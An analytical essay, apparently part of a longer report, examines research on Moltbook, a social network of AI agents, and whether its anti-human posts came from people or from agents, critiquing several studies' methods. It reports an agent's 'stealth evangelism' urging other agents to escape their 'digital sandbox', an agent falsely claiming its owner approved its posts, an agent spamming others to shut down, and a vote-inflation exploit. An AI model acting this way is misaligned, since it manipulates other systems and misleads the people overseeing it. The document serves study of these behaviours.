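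The networks also differ in who set up the agents. Dube and colleagues describe Chirper.ai's agents as preset, while Moltbook's mostly came from individual operators who connected their own OpenClaw agents. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier writers often described conversations on Chirper.ai as a performance that mimicked human data. Much of Moltbook could be described the same way.

### After February

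All the counts of friendly and hostile posts above come from the site's first three weeks, when reporters were watching. The closest later evidence comes from Cha and Kim, who studied posts from 19 April to 3 May. They asked when agents write as a group with common interests, as in "we agents", and whether news events prompt them to do so.

A model checked whether each post drew an explicit line between agents and someone else, such as humans, AI companies or regulators. Of 300 ordinary posts, 15 (5%) did. Because the sample is small, the true share for such posts could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. Of 236 posts about legal and political news, such as court rulings on AI, 26.7% did.

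Posts that set agents apart from another group, most often AI companies, regulators or unspecified "humans", were not necessarily hostile. "Humans are the enemy" sets agents apart, but so does "Courts should ask what agents are for before deciding who is liable". It would be hard to write a manifesto against humanity without making such a distinction, so openly anti-human posts were probably well below 5% of ordinary posts in spring. The sample is too small to tell whether they had become more or less common since early February, when the figure was 0.47%.

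A few authors wrote most of the strongest group statements. These were posts that spoke for AI agents as a class and did at least two of three things: claim a shared situation, set agents apart from others, or say what agents are owed or threatened by. Only 26 of 227 authors wrote any, and two of them wrote 44% of the total. When Cha and Kim used Claude Sonnet to check 50 of these posts, its labels matched theirs on only 19, so the count may be too high.

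## Who was behind the hostile Moltbook posts

At least one hostile Moltbook post has a known human source. The Daily Dot reported that an X user, @KookCapitalLLC, published screenshots showing that they had told their own bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Few cases are this simple, because most operators have never explained what they told their agents.

### How a person can be the source

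The most direct way for a person to post as an agent is to write the post themselves, without using an AI model. Moltbook has no button for posting. An agent posts by sending the site a short command with its key, and a person can send the same command. The security firm Wiz examined the site on 31 January, and its report *Hacking Moltbook* includes an example of such a post. Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

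For the first few days, people could post as someone else's agent. Wiz found that anyone who looked in the code of Moltbook's web pages could get into the site's database. They could then copy any registered agent's key and rewrite existing posts. Wiz's researchers tested the rewriting by changing one post. Moltbook closed the last of these security holes by 01:00 UTC on 1 February. Wiz's report gives no example of anyone else using them, but someone could have forged or altered posts before then.

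A person can also tell the model what to write, as @KookCapitalLLC did, or put the instruction in its persona file once. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Scott Alexander describes agents that posted as a pirate and a rabbi, and assumes their operators assigned them these roles. An agent told to play a robot revolutionary would keep posting in that role without further instruction.

One person can run many accounts and make their message look like a crowd's. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register more agents with a simple loop of code.

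That ratio counts every registered agent, active or not. In data collected up to 10 February, Li found 55,932 accounts that had written something and 18,651 owners. If the list of owners was complete, that is about three active agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". This fairly describes who registered the accounts, but it doesn't establish who chose the words, since an operator with 88 bots is unlikely to write each post by hand.

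Some fleets of accounts did post. Zhang and colleagues found 141 accounts with numbered versions of the same name, and an identical crypto command posted under 136 names. Overall, 13.7% of agents showed at least one sign of coordination, such as numbered names, duplicate text or matching hours of activity. These signs are weak evidence, because agents with different owners may copy the same popular template.

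### Three viral screenshots

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. In a post quoted by 9to5Mac, he reported that two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed a post that did not exist. According to Reason (2026), one of the two real posts suggested that agents create their own language, and the bot's owner was marketing an app for messages between AIs.

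Business Today (2026) reports a similar finding by MIT Technology Review. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy had shared a post calling for spaces where humans could not watch bots talk to each other. The magazine found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it. This may be one of the posts that Stewart traced, so the two findings shouldn't be counted as independent. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* adds other popular fakes, including a post in which an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details.

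These cases show that some of the most alarming material had a commercial motive. They are weaker evidence about hostile posts in general, because Stewart picked the three screenshots for having gone viral. All three were also about secrecy, and a post about private channels for agents is not necessarily hostile to people.

When a post is linked to a marketer, the marketer may have typed or ordered it. But an agent that has spent days helping its owner build a messaging app has text about that app in its context window, and might recommend it without being asked. Alexander found that the owner of Eudaemon_0, a prominent agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, had made the messaging app the agent preferred. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, he reads this as "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human control.

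Stewart told Fortune (2026) that the site was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and something in between.

### An agent of his own

To test whether an agent would produce this sort of material, Alexander asked his own copy of Claude to take part in Moltbook. It wrote comments much like the others on the site, he reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*. He also points out that comments arrived too quickly for people to have typed them all.

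The trial shows that Claude could write the site's ordinary philosophical talk, so a reader can't dismiss a Moltbook comment as human writing just because it sounds strange. But it doesn't show that Claude would call for a purge, because it involved only one agent, he doesn't give his exact prompt, and the agent wrote comments rather than a manifesto against humanity.

His agent also drew on its work. When he asked whether its posts were sincere, it said they were some mixture of sincerity and imitation, and that it had connected a comment about losing its memory to the files it was fixing for him. Another agent, whose owner used it for reminders to pray, offered other agents an Islamic view of their problems. Neither owner seems to have asked for these opinions, so an owner can shape what an agent says about itself or about people just by giving it a job.

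A few days later, Alexander searched X for the prompts that operators had used. He found four examples, counting one agent that posted about its prompt instead of following it. Most were some version of "go viral" or "post something provocative". Four examples are too few to estimate what most operators did, and people who publish their prompts may not be typical.

Still, such prompts make it harder to say who was behind a post. Suppose an operator writes "post something provocative" and the agent declares humans obsolete. The post wouldn't exist without the operator's request, but the operator didn't ask for hostility. The model picked humanity as the target, and another model might have picked a different one, such as its readers' code.

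Some operators deny pushing their agents this way. The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism said it did so "while I slept". Another owner said he had told his agent to save the environment, and that it decided by itself to spam other agents with messages meant to make them shut down. Alexander doubts both accounts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, he guesses that the typical agent was following a prompt like "write something interesting", and that the few projects that lasted more than a day had human guidance or a standing instruction.

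### Looking for people in the gaps between posts

Li tried to settle the matter for the site as a whole. Because the heartbeat runs on a timer, an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. A person may prompt it at any moment, which should make the intervals irregular. For each account, Li took the gaps between posts and calculated their coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

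The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their average. Suppose one agent's posts come 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours apart. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.14 hours, so the coefficient is 0.14 ÷ 4 = 0.035. Another agent also posts six times in 20 hours, but with gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 11, 0.5 and 8 hours. Its average gap is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is about 4.6 hours, so its coefficient is 1.15.

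Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. The other 46,094 accounts, or 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify, so Li could class just under 10% of all accounts as human-influenced.

The method can only detect people who step in at irregular times, so the coefficient is at best a measure of who decided when to post. If an operator writes "despise humanity" in a persona file and then leaves the agent alone, the agent will post its contempt on a regular timer and count as autonomous. An agent told to "post now, about anything you like" may choose its own subject and still count as human-influenced.

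### Why an unattended agent can look irregular

The coefficient has problems even as a measure of when people step in, because an agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts at random on a fraction *p* of those occasions, its long-run coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts one time in four would score about 0.87, which puts it in the unclear group even though no person intervened. To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three times out of four.

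The site's shutdown could raise regular agents' coefficients of variation even further. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, by Li's account. Suppose an agent posted every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, with a 44-hour gap in between. Its 19 gaps would average 6.1 hours with a standard deviation of 8.9 hours, for a coefficient of 1.46. Li would class this agent as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. The paper describes removing gaps of under a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. Agents that posted only before or only after the shutdown would not be affected.

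Many agents also ran on personal computers, which their owners switch off. Zhang and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours, and took this as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. They may be right, but agents running on laptops that sleep when closed would show the same daily pattern, and the overnight gaps would raise the coefficient.

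A different test of regularity gave nearly the opposite result. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) classed 30,076 of 38,199 Moltbook accounts, or 79%, as running on a regular schedule. All of the accounts had existed for at least 15 days, written at least ten posts or comments, and had at most one silence longer than a week.

Much of the difference comes from how strict the tests are. Lai and colleagues require, roughly, that at least half of an account's gaps lie within a factor of 2.7 of its median gap (assuming they used natural logarithms). In the irregular series above, the median gap is 0.5 hours and three of the five gaps fall within that range, so the series would meet the spacing requirement. Their test also ignores a single long shutdown. They included comments and selected accounts differently, so the 79% and the 15.3% do not measure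 the same quantity. But if the same series can look scheduled on one reasonable test and human on another, neither percentage reliably counts the agents that acted alone.

### What the other signals and the shutdown add

Li looked for confirmation in two other signals. The first was content, such as advertising phrases, reports of finished tasks or laboured talk about being an AI. The second was ownership, judged from the follower count and name of the X account that had claimed the agent. If irregular timing reveals human involvement, accounts that post irregularly might advertise more or be claimed more often by throwaway X accounts. Neither signal was related to timing. Both associations had a strength of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than chance would produce.

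Li concludes that the three signals measure different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since a person can schedule advertisements as easily as post them by hand. But the result would be the same if the timing had little to do with people. Li accepts that the signals can't confirm each other and relies mainly on the shutdown instead.

When the site came back, every agent needed a new key. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li explains that human-operated agents returned first because the automatic ones had to wait for their owners to notice and reconnect them. But elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% on 3–6 February, and says heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. These explanations contradict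 each other. The 36.9% also doesn't match the 54.8% reported for the full two weeks, and may come from an earlier version of the data.

Both percentages could be correct even though the explanations conflict. Accounts that returned within six hours had probably posted before the shutdown, so their posting records would include the long gap it caused, and that gap alone could make them look irregular. The second figure comes from three-day windows, and the window for 3–6 February starts after the shutdown. It therefore excludes the gap, and the same agents may look regular again. If so, the shutdown created part of the pattern that Li uses to confirm the method.

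It isn't clear how long the shutdown lasted. The start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart rather than 44, and Li counts 101 comments by four busy accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly down. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### The first "anti-human" post, and the fall that followed

Li concludes that the viral stories about Moltbook were "overwhelmingly human-driven", after searching for six themes, identifying the first account to mention each one, and comparing how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

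| Theme | First account's timing | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-human | Mixed (0.881) | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.22-fold |
| "My human" | Not classified | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.93-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.88-fold |
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.53-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | – | – | 2.48-fold |
| Secret language | Not classified | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.55-fold |

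According to the abstract, four of the six themes came from accounts with irregular timing, but the results show three. An earlier abstract, quoted by Complex, also listed three, with one theme mixed and two unclassified. The extra theme is the anti-human one, which Li later counted as human-seeded because it had fallen so much.

The account that first posted on this theme scored 0.881, in the unclear range. An unattended agent that posted on about 22% of its heartbeats would get the same score, but a person might also have been prompting the account now and then, and the score doesn't show which is more likely.

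Li also stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the six accounts that started themes could be classified, and only 15.3% of all the accounts Li classified were autonomous. Four classified accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), so the finding is unsurprising.

The first "anti-human" post may not have been hostile, because Li's search terms included "humans are", which would match "humans are good company". It also may not have started a trend, since thousands of agents running similar models with similar instructions could have reached the same theme separately.

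Li argues that hostile posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after the shutdown because they had depended on people, who had to reconnect their agents before they could prompt them again. But autonomous agents lost their keys too, and 474 of the 629 accounts classed as autonomous early on posted nothing in the later period. The fall therefore doesn't show whether the hostile posts came from autonomous agents or from agents prompted by people.

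All six themes fell, by a median of about 2.7-fold, as one would expect of themes chosen because they were conspicuous in the first few days. Casual social posts also fell by 59.8%, while technical posts rose by 33.4%. Li attributes the second-largest fall, in "my human", to a disruption of the site's suggested topics rather than to people being absent. Anyone who accepts that explanation needs a reason to explain the fall in the anti-human theme differently.

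The share of anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06%. A fall of the median amount would have left it at 0.16%, so something beyond the general decline probably affected these posts. A few operators who had been requesting hostile posts may have lost interest. Or agents may have talked less about humans in general, which would show up as less hostility because the search terms were broad. The 5,295 slogan posts of 31 January can't explain the extra drop, because including them would have put the earlier share well above 0.43%.

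The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Li's. People could easily produce hostile posts, and some did. After the shutdown, hostile posts declined more than posts on other themes, which is consistent with a small number of operators having kept them going. The timing data don't show either that people wrote most of the hostile posts or that agents produced them on their own.

### Four accounts and a third of the comments

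Two studies together provide a stronger case for human organisation. Zhang and colleagues list the four highest-scoring posts on the site. An account named Cybercassi posted "NUCLEAR WAR". SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan posted the other three, which urged agents towards awakening or autonomy. Li found that these three accounts and WinWard were the four busiest commenters. The four wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of all those collected up to 5 February. In the collection used by Zhang and colleagues, they wrote about 28%.

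The four accounts seem to have worked together. At least two of them commented on each of 877 posts, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Nearly all of their comments with a readable date were posted on 5 February, after which they almost stopped. They mostly commented on new posts with few votes, where an early comment is easy to see.

Close timing is weaker evidence of a link between accounts on Moltbook than it would be elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that half of first comments arrived within 16 seconds of the post, so unrelated bots watching the same feed could easily reply within moments of each other. But the four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reply to a post. Several of them repeatedly replying close together after such a delay, on the same day, is harder to explain by chance.

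Li first takes this as proof that one person controlled the accounts, then reports evidence against it. The accounts' comments varied more than other agents' did. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, pairs of comments by the same account averaged 0.157, compared with 0.258 for ordinary commenters. Li suggests that there may have been several operators, or one who deliberately varied the prompts.

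The varied comments don't rule out a single operator, because a program that asks a language model to respond to each post will produce different comments for different posts. Comments by two different accounts in the group were also about as similar (0.160) as comments by the same account, so none of the four had a recognisable style. This would fit either one program running all four accounts or four operators using similar software. Coordination is likely, but the number of people behind it is unknown.

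The three awakening posts were probably part of an organised campaign, and their enormous scores are a poor guide to what other agents liked. Readers could easily have mistaken them for the site's most popular ideas. Neither study identifies the operators or establishes who composed the posts. Someone running a script for attention could have written "Breaking Free from Human Chains" personally, or asked a model for something that would spread and posted the result.

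### What operators say they wanted

Most of this evidence is indirect, but Lai and colleagues questioned operators directly. They interviewed 11 in July and August 2026 and surveyed another 53 in August and September. All 11 interviewees had joined at least partly to explore. One was "looking for something weird to happen" and hoped his agent might have an original thought. Another wanted his agent to take on a life of its own. An investor wanted angles on the market he hadn't considered, and a cybersecurity entrepreneur thought his agent might serve as a brand ambassador.

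The people running the agents had usually customized them. In the survey, 52.8% had supplied material of their own and 45.3% had written a persona. About 94% had changed the agent's set-up at some point, and roughly two-thirds made changes at least weekly. One interviewee, an artist, had given his agent theology, an invented religion and slug biology, and was surprised when it developed themes he had never mentioned. Another had started his agent on food affordability and added finance when it became repetitive.

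These operators mostly set a direction and let the agent write. This falls between the two popular accounts of Moltbook, that people faked everything or that the agents spoke for themselves. Outsiders can't easily detect the operator's influence, because an agent that has a strong persona and runs on a regular timer leaves no trace of the person who designed it.

One agent wrote rebellious-sounding posts to attract customers for its owner's project. The owner, an entrepreneur, told Lai and colleagues that he "didn't really care too much" what the agent wrote, as long as it earned votes and nobody flagged it as spam. When the researchers sent the agent questions through him, it described a strategy of "stealth evangelism", in which it made other agents want to break out of their "digital sandbox" and mentioned the project only if they asked how. The strategy succeeded if another agent wanted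 to hire a human for a physical task. Someone who saw only the posts might think the agent was planning an escape. The agent insisted that it believed what it wrote.

Such statements from agents deserve little trust. Another agent told the researchers that it could not post replies without its owner's approval, but the owner said that there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours. If an agent can be wrong about whether someone checks its posts, its assurance that nobody told it what to write isn't good evidence.

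The interviews reveal little about the hostile posts. The standard questions didn't cover them, and Moltbook keeps no record of whether an operator drafted or edited a post. The interviewees were all men, and eight worked in technology. Lai and colleagues recruited owners they could reach whose agents had stayed active for at least four weeks, so they would not have invited someone who opened an account on 30 January, posted a manifesto and stopped using it within days.

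## Whether Moltbook agents copied one another or chased votes

Moltbook agents could read one another's posts and see how many votes each post had. An agent that called humans obsolete might therefore have been repeating something in its context window, or writing more of what had earned it votes before. Its operator might also have watched the votes and adjusted the agent to win more.

These explanations predict different patterns. If an agent copies what is in its context window, the copying should be strongest in direct replies and fade once the agent runs again and reads something else. If it follows votes, its later posts should increasingly resemble its own high-scoring ones. An operator's tuning is harder to detect from the posts alone.

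### Why identical posts are weak evidence of copying

Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of comments in the site's first nine days were exact duplicates, compared with about a fifth of posts. An account running a script can produce duplicates without reading anything, so they don't necessarily show that agents copied one another. The most repeated comment, a short text about contemplation, appeared 10,637 times and is associated with a single account, botcrong, which wrote 15,515 comments in all.

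Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, combined ten public collections, with more than a million posts from the site's first month. They found that 57.2% of the posts were commands for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. Agents published 356,389 of these on 9 February alone. The commands look alike because the scheme requires a fixed format.

Agents can also sound alike because they have read the same instructions or had similar training. Moltbook's skill file included the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today", so two agents that wrote about "my human" may never have seen each other's posts. *Autoreflection* counts 858 posts and comments that mention the Ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after every plank has been replaced. Many agents could have thought of it separately, since they had read in their files that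 they woke without memories.

### How talk of being an agent spread

*Autoreflection* offers better evidence of copying in its close reading of Moltbook's first days. In the seventh post on the site, on 28 January, an agent called Dominus asked whether it experienced anything while it learned or was "just executing instructions". Other agents soon took up the theme and referred to one another. DuckBot described agents as "Code that woke up and started asking questions." S1nth wrote that it had already joined the "76-comment existential spiral" that Dominus had caused. Carlotta, which welcomed Moltbook as a space for agents rather than a place to perform for humans, mentioned posts by Dominus, DuckBot and Jelly.

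These agents had clearly read one another's posts. The models were older than Moltbook, so what they knew about the site had to come from their context windows. But *Autoreflection* attributes their reflective tone mainly to OpenClaw's template files, which include lines such as "You're becoming someone". The early posts gave the agents a shared conversation to refer to.

An unusual word is easier to trace than a common theme. On 29 January, AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, brought up isnad, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to check whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. Within hours, another agent, eudaemon_0, was using AI-Noon's religious vocabulary. It later applied isnad to tracing who had written and checked the code agents shared. By 8 February, 4,618 posts and comments by other agents contained the word. Of these, 69% named neither agent,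 1,431 named eudaemon_0, and 34 named AI-Noon.

Thousands of agents are very unlikely to have separately thought of using a term from Islamic scholarship. They also didn't need long conversations to pick it up, since eudaemon_0 replied to AI-Noon only eight times. But eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in 11 days, so many agents would have come across the terms it used often. A hostile phrase could spread the same way if a very active account kept using it, but *Autoreflection* does not trace one.

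### What agents picked up from a thread

Hostility between agents tended to cluster in threads. Feng and colleagues had a language model label posts and comments that attacked another agent, so their figures don't cover attacks on humanity. Attacks on agents made up 13.7% of the comments under posts that were attacks, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When the first comment was an attack, the share among later comments rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. Agents may have copied the tone of what they had just read. The subject could also explain the clustering, since a post about politics may draw insults from agents that would have been rude anyway.

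Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Form Without Function*, using posts and comments they collected up to 9 March. Only 29.8% of toxic comments were under toxic posts, while 61.0% of safe comments were under safe posts. They took this to mean that toxicity came mostly from the commenters, regardless of the post. But only 3.1% of all posts and comments were toxic, while 39.2% were safe. If toxic comments had been scattered at random, about 3% would have been under toxic posts, assuming those posts drew a typical number of comments. The actual share was almost ten times higher, which supports Feng and colleagues.

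Reading a post had little effect on what an agent wrote later. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared each post an agent commented on with the 20 posts the agent wrote before commenting and the 20 it wrote after. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post than the earlier ones. Using a random post from the same day instead gave much the same result.

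This fits Dube and colleagues' argument that apparent social learning on Moltbook is mostly a response to whatever is in the context window at the time. That text is gone the next time the agent runs, unless a memory file has preserved it. The spread of "isnad" is compatible with this, because an agent could pick up a term from others and keep writing about its usual subjects, and one borrowed word would barely change a comparison of 20 whole posts.

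### Replies to hostile posts

Zhang and colleagues also looked at how agents replied to posts that the study's software had flagged as attacks. They classed 17.0% of the replies as philosophical engagement, 7.5% as defensive, such as warnings or reports, and 4.9% as compliant. The remaining 71% or so were neutral. Anti-human rhetoric made up only a small part of the flagged posts, so these percentages mostly describe reactions to other kinds of content.

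In one passage, the paper reports that 17% of responses to "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" treated it as a legitimate philosophical position. The post had 2,966 comments, so 17% would be about 500. But the paper gives no separate count for this post, and no figures for defensive or compliant replies to it. The 17% is probably the overall result, repeated as though it described the manifesto, so we don't know how agents received the site's best-known call for a purge.

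Philosophical engagement can also include disagreement. An agent that answered the manifesto with "Without humans, who would have written the books we learned from?" would be rejecting it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents cannot tell a dangerous post from an interesting one, but arguing against a bad idea is often a sensible response to it. Some agents also rejected false claims directly. When an account called SHAKEAI announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with its "Constitutional Core", eudaemon_0 denied it six minutes later and told readers to check who had written a post before trusting it.

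Zerhoudi and colleagues used software trained on human debates to classify how comments related to what they answered. It found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases and disagreement in only 0.01%. The software probably missed most disagreements, since Feng and colleagues found open attacks in several percent of comments. Still, the many duplicate comments on the site make it plausible that agents often ignored what a post said.

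### Few conversations went back and forth

Every large study found very little back-and-forth. In the archive that Zhang and colleagues used, 88.8% of comments replied directly to the post and only 0.09% were two or more levels below those. Over the longer period that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, 85.6% of threads contained no reply to a comment, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts.

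Agents also seldom commented on anything by the agents who had commented on their posts. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.1% of these links were reciprocal, Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3%, and Feng and colleagues found 2.9%. Li found only 1.09%, but had collected just 11.6% of the site's comments, so many returned comments were probably missing. With so few exchanges, agents had little chance to talk one another into hostility over many turns, as two models might in a long private conversation.

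Zhang and colleagues divided agents into four groups by how often they used words about identity and autonomy. The group that used these words most had interacted with 22.1 other agents on average, compared with 35.4 for the next group. Zhang and colleagues call the top group the most isolated, but the group that used these words least had interacted with only 18.0.

The instructions may explain part of this. Until about 1 March, the steps that agents followed at each heartbeat did not include checking their own posts for replies. Moltbook then made this the top priority. The change made no visible difference in the next four days, when the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that it needed more time, but it is not obvious why, since agents that woke every 30 minutes would have read the new instructions nearly 200 times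 in those four days.

Li reports that 97.1% of anti-human content was at "depth 0", outside reply threads, and takes this as a sign that people injected it rather than agents developing it in conversation. That share is somewhat above the 91% average for the six themes in Li's study. Li describes depth 0 as new posts in this analysis, but elsewhere uses the shallowest level for comments that answer a post directly. If the 97.1% includes those comments, it is hardly unusual, since 93.8% of all comments on the site answered a post directly.

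Even if the figure covers only new posts, it doesn't show who was behind them. An unattended agent could read a manifesto in the feed and then post its own. The figure does suggest that agents rarely arrived at hostile statements by arguing with each other in a thread.

### Whether votes changed what agents wrote

Two studies seem to disagree about whether agents responded to votes. Li, Li and Zhou found that agents ignored votes, while Feng and colleagues concluded that agents "respond strongly to social rewards".

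Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten. In each group, they picked out the three posts with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones, using software that places texts with similar meanings close together:

net progress = change in distance from low-scoring posts − change in distance from high-scoring posts

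Suppose an agent's distance from its low-scoring posts rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and its distance from its high-scoring posts falls from 0.40 to 0.35. Its net progress is 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07, so it has moved towards the kind of post that scored well. Across all the agents, net progress centred on zero. Li, Li and Zhou also shuffled the scores within each group, so that they were unrelated to the posts, and got almost the same results. A second version of the test, based on wording instead of meaning, had the same outcome.

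The test could easily miss a small effect, because many posts had no votes to learn from. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, so in a typical group of ten, about five would tie at zero and the choice of the three "worst" would be arbitrary. An average could also hide a few agents that did follow votes. Still, if votes had strongly shaped what most active agents wrote, the real scores should have given a different result from the shuffled ones.

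Feng and colleagues studied 9,214 agents that had a stated persona and at least three posts. They compared each agent's persona with its posts before and after its most upvoted post. For 71.0% of the agents, the later posts matched the persona less well than the earlier ones, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

This shows that agents moved away from their personas, but not that they moved towards what readers rewarded. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the later posts resembled the successful one. They also didn't compare this with the result from a random dividing point, although their data show that agents drifted from their personas over time anyway. Average similarity fell from 0.509 to 0.476 in the first week. A new agent often introduces itself first and then writes about other subjects, so almost any dividing point might show a fall.

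The flood of token commands could have made the fall larger. For example, an agent might have written its most popular post on 3 February and then sent dozens of mbc-20 commands on 9 February. Its later posts would look nothing like its persona, regardless of how readers had reacted to the popular one. According to *Autoreflection*, the data Li, Li and Zhou used ended on 8 February, the day before the flood.

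Feng and colleagues also report that popular agents posted more after their most upvoted post. Among the agents with the most karma, Moltbook's running total of votes, about 60% of posts came after the most upvoted one, compared with about 35% around the middle of the ranking. If chance determines which of an agent's *n* posts gets the most upvotes, the average share that comes after it is (*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*, which is 33% for three posts and 43% for seven. The 35% is therefore about what chance would produce for agents that posted only a few times. Chance alone doesn't explain the 60%, but agents that kept posting also had more opportunities to collect karma.

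The measurements in both studies can be right, because an agent can drift from its persona, and even post more after a success, without imitating its successful posts. The conclusion that rewards caused the drift has much weaker support. Li, Li and Zhou have the better test of whether votes changed what agents wrote about, because they checked their result against shuffled scores.

### Why Moltbook's scores are unreliable

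Votes might show what agents liked even if agents didn't learn from them. Zhang and colleagues report that posts flagged as attacks averaged 309.3 points, compared with 51.3 for other posts, and conclude that the site rewarded attacks. But one or two posts could account for most of that gap.

Zhang and colleagues don't say how many posts their software flagged, but their other averages imply about 5,600. The 137,485 posts in the archive had about 8.5 million points in total, and the two averages produce that total only if the flagged posts had about 1.74 million points between them. The four highest-scoring posts on the site had between 585,886 and 730,718 points each. Zhang and colleagues list all four as attacks, but any three of them would exceed 1.74 million points, so the average of 309.3 can include at most two.

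One of the two is probably "Awakening Code", with 719,000 points, since they use it as an example of an attack. Without it, the remaining flagged posts would average about 182 points. If the software also flagged one of the other three, the rest would average between 52 and 78 points, not far above the average for ordinary posts. Even a reliable average would be weak evidence of how readers received anti-human posts, since most of the flagged posts were of other kinds. "TOTAL PURGE" had 190 points.

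The highest scores are suspicious. Only 27,269 agents appear in the archive, yet one post had 730,718 points, or about 27 per agent. The top two posts, "NUCLEAR WAR" and "Awakening to Autonomy", were ten points apart. Three of the top four posts came from accounts that appear to have worked together.

Agents could also cheat the vote count. In a post called "The Scoreboard is Fake", an agent named CircuitDreamer published working code that sent 50 votes at once. A site normally checks whether a voter has already voted before it records the vote. If 50 requests arrive together, each can pass the check before the site records any of them. Zhang and colleagues do not establish that the top posts got their points this way, but someone could have used this method to inflate those posts' scores.

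Other collections show no sign of such high scores. The most upvoted post that Zerhoudi and colleagues found had 7,858 upvotes. In Li's data, nearly 227,000 posts had about 1.9 million upvotes in total, less than the 2.8 million points that Zhang and colleagues list for the top four posts alone. Moltbook may have corrected the scores, or the later collections may have missed the posts.

Ordinary votes are not very informative either. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that votes did not reflect quality, because upvotes had almost no correlation with a post's length or whether it contained a link. These are poor measures of quality, so agents might still have voted for good posts. But agents rarely downvoted anything, so votes did little to separate harmful authors from others. The ten authors with the most harmful content received 368 upvotes for every downvote, compared with about 163 for posts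 across the site and about 785 for comments.

### Posts written to win votes

Some posts openly asked for votes. Li found 118 identical posts that read "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". They proposed that agents upvote each other, and added a slogan against humans. The same slogan appears in the flood of more than 5,000 posts on 31 January, so these posts are probably from the same campaign. They clearly used hostility to seek votes, though whoever ran the accounts may not have cared much about humans either way.

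Li attributes these posts to people because the accounts posted at very irregular times, but the repeated text and the request for karma are better reasons to suspect that an operator was running a script. Li's keyword search for anti-human content would not have counted the posts because it did not include the phrase "No more humans".

Agents and operators who wanted upvotes had no obvious need to attack people, since they could write about the topics suggested in the skill file. Li found that posts matching those topics averaged 38.16 upvotes, compared with 7.74 for all other posts. Of the 5,585 matching posts, 3,110 were about life as an AI, 1,720 asked for advice on a problem, and 755 were about helping "my human".

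The skill file may not have caused the higher scores. Li identified the posts by phrases such as "stuck on" and "being an AI", which an agent could use without following the file's advice. Li also found promotional content in 52.5% of the other posts, compared with 16.6% of the matching posts, so the matching posts may have scored higher because readers disliked spam. Because Li reports one average for all the matching posts, it isn't clear whether those about helping humans did as well as those about being an AI.

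Li also found that threads started by accounts with irregular timing drew an average of 24.31 comments, compared with 14.68 for regular ones. Li suggests that human operators wrote the irregular accounts' posts to get responses. But those posts were also longer, at 119 words compared with 67. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer got any response, compared with 84.8% of those with at least 500 words. Length may account for much of the difference in comments, whoever wrote the posts.

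Moltbook could change what agents did by rewriting their instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files to compare activity before and after each change. In early versions, Moltbook encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but few did. Around 1 March, Moltbook added upvoting to the heartbeat instructions, and the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. In the same rewrite, Moltbook told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%.

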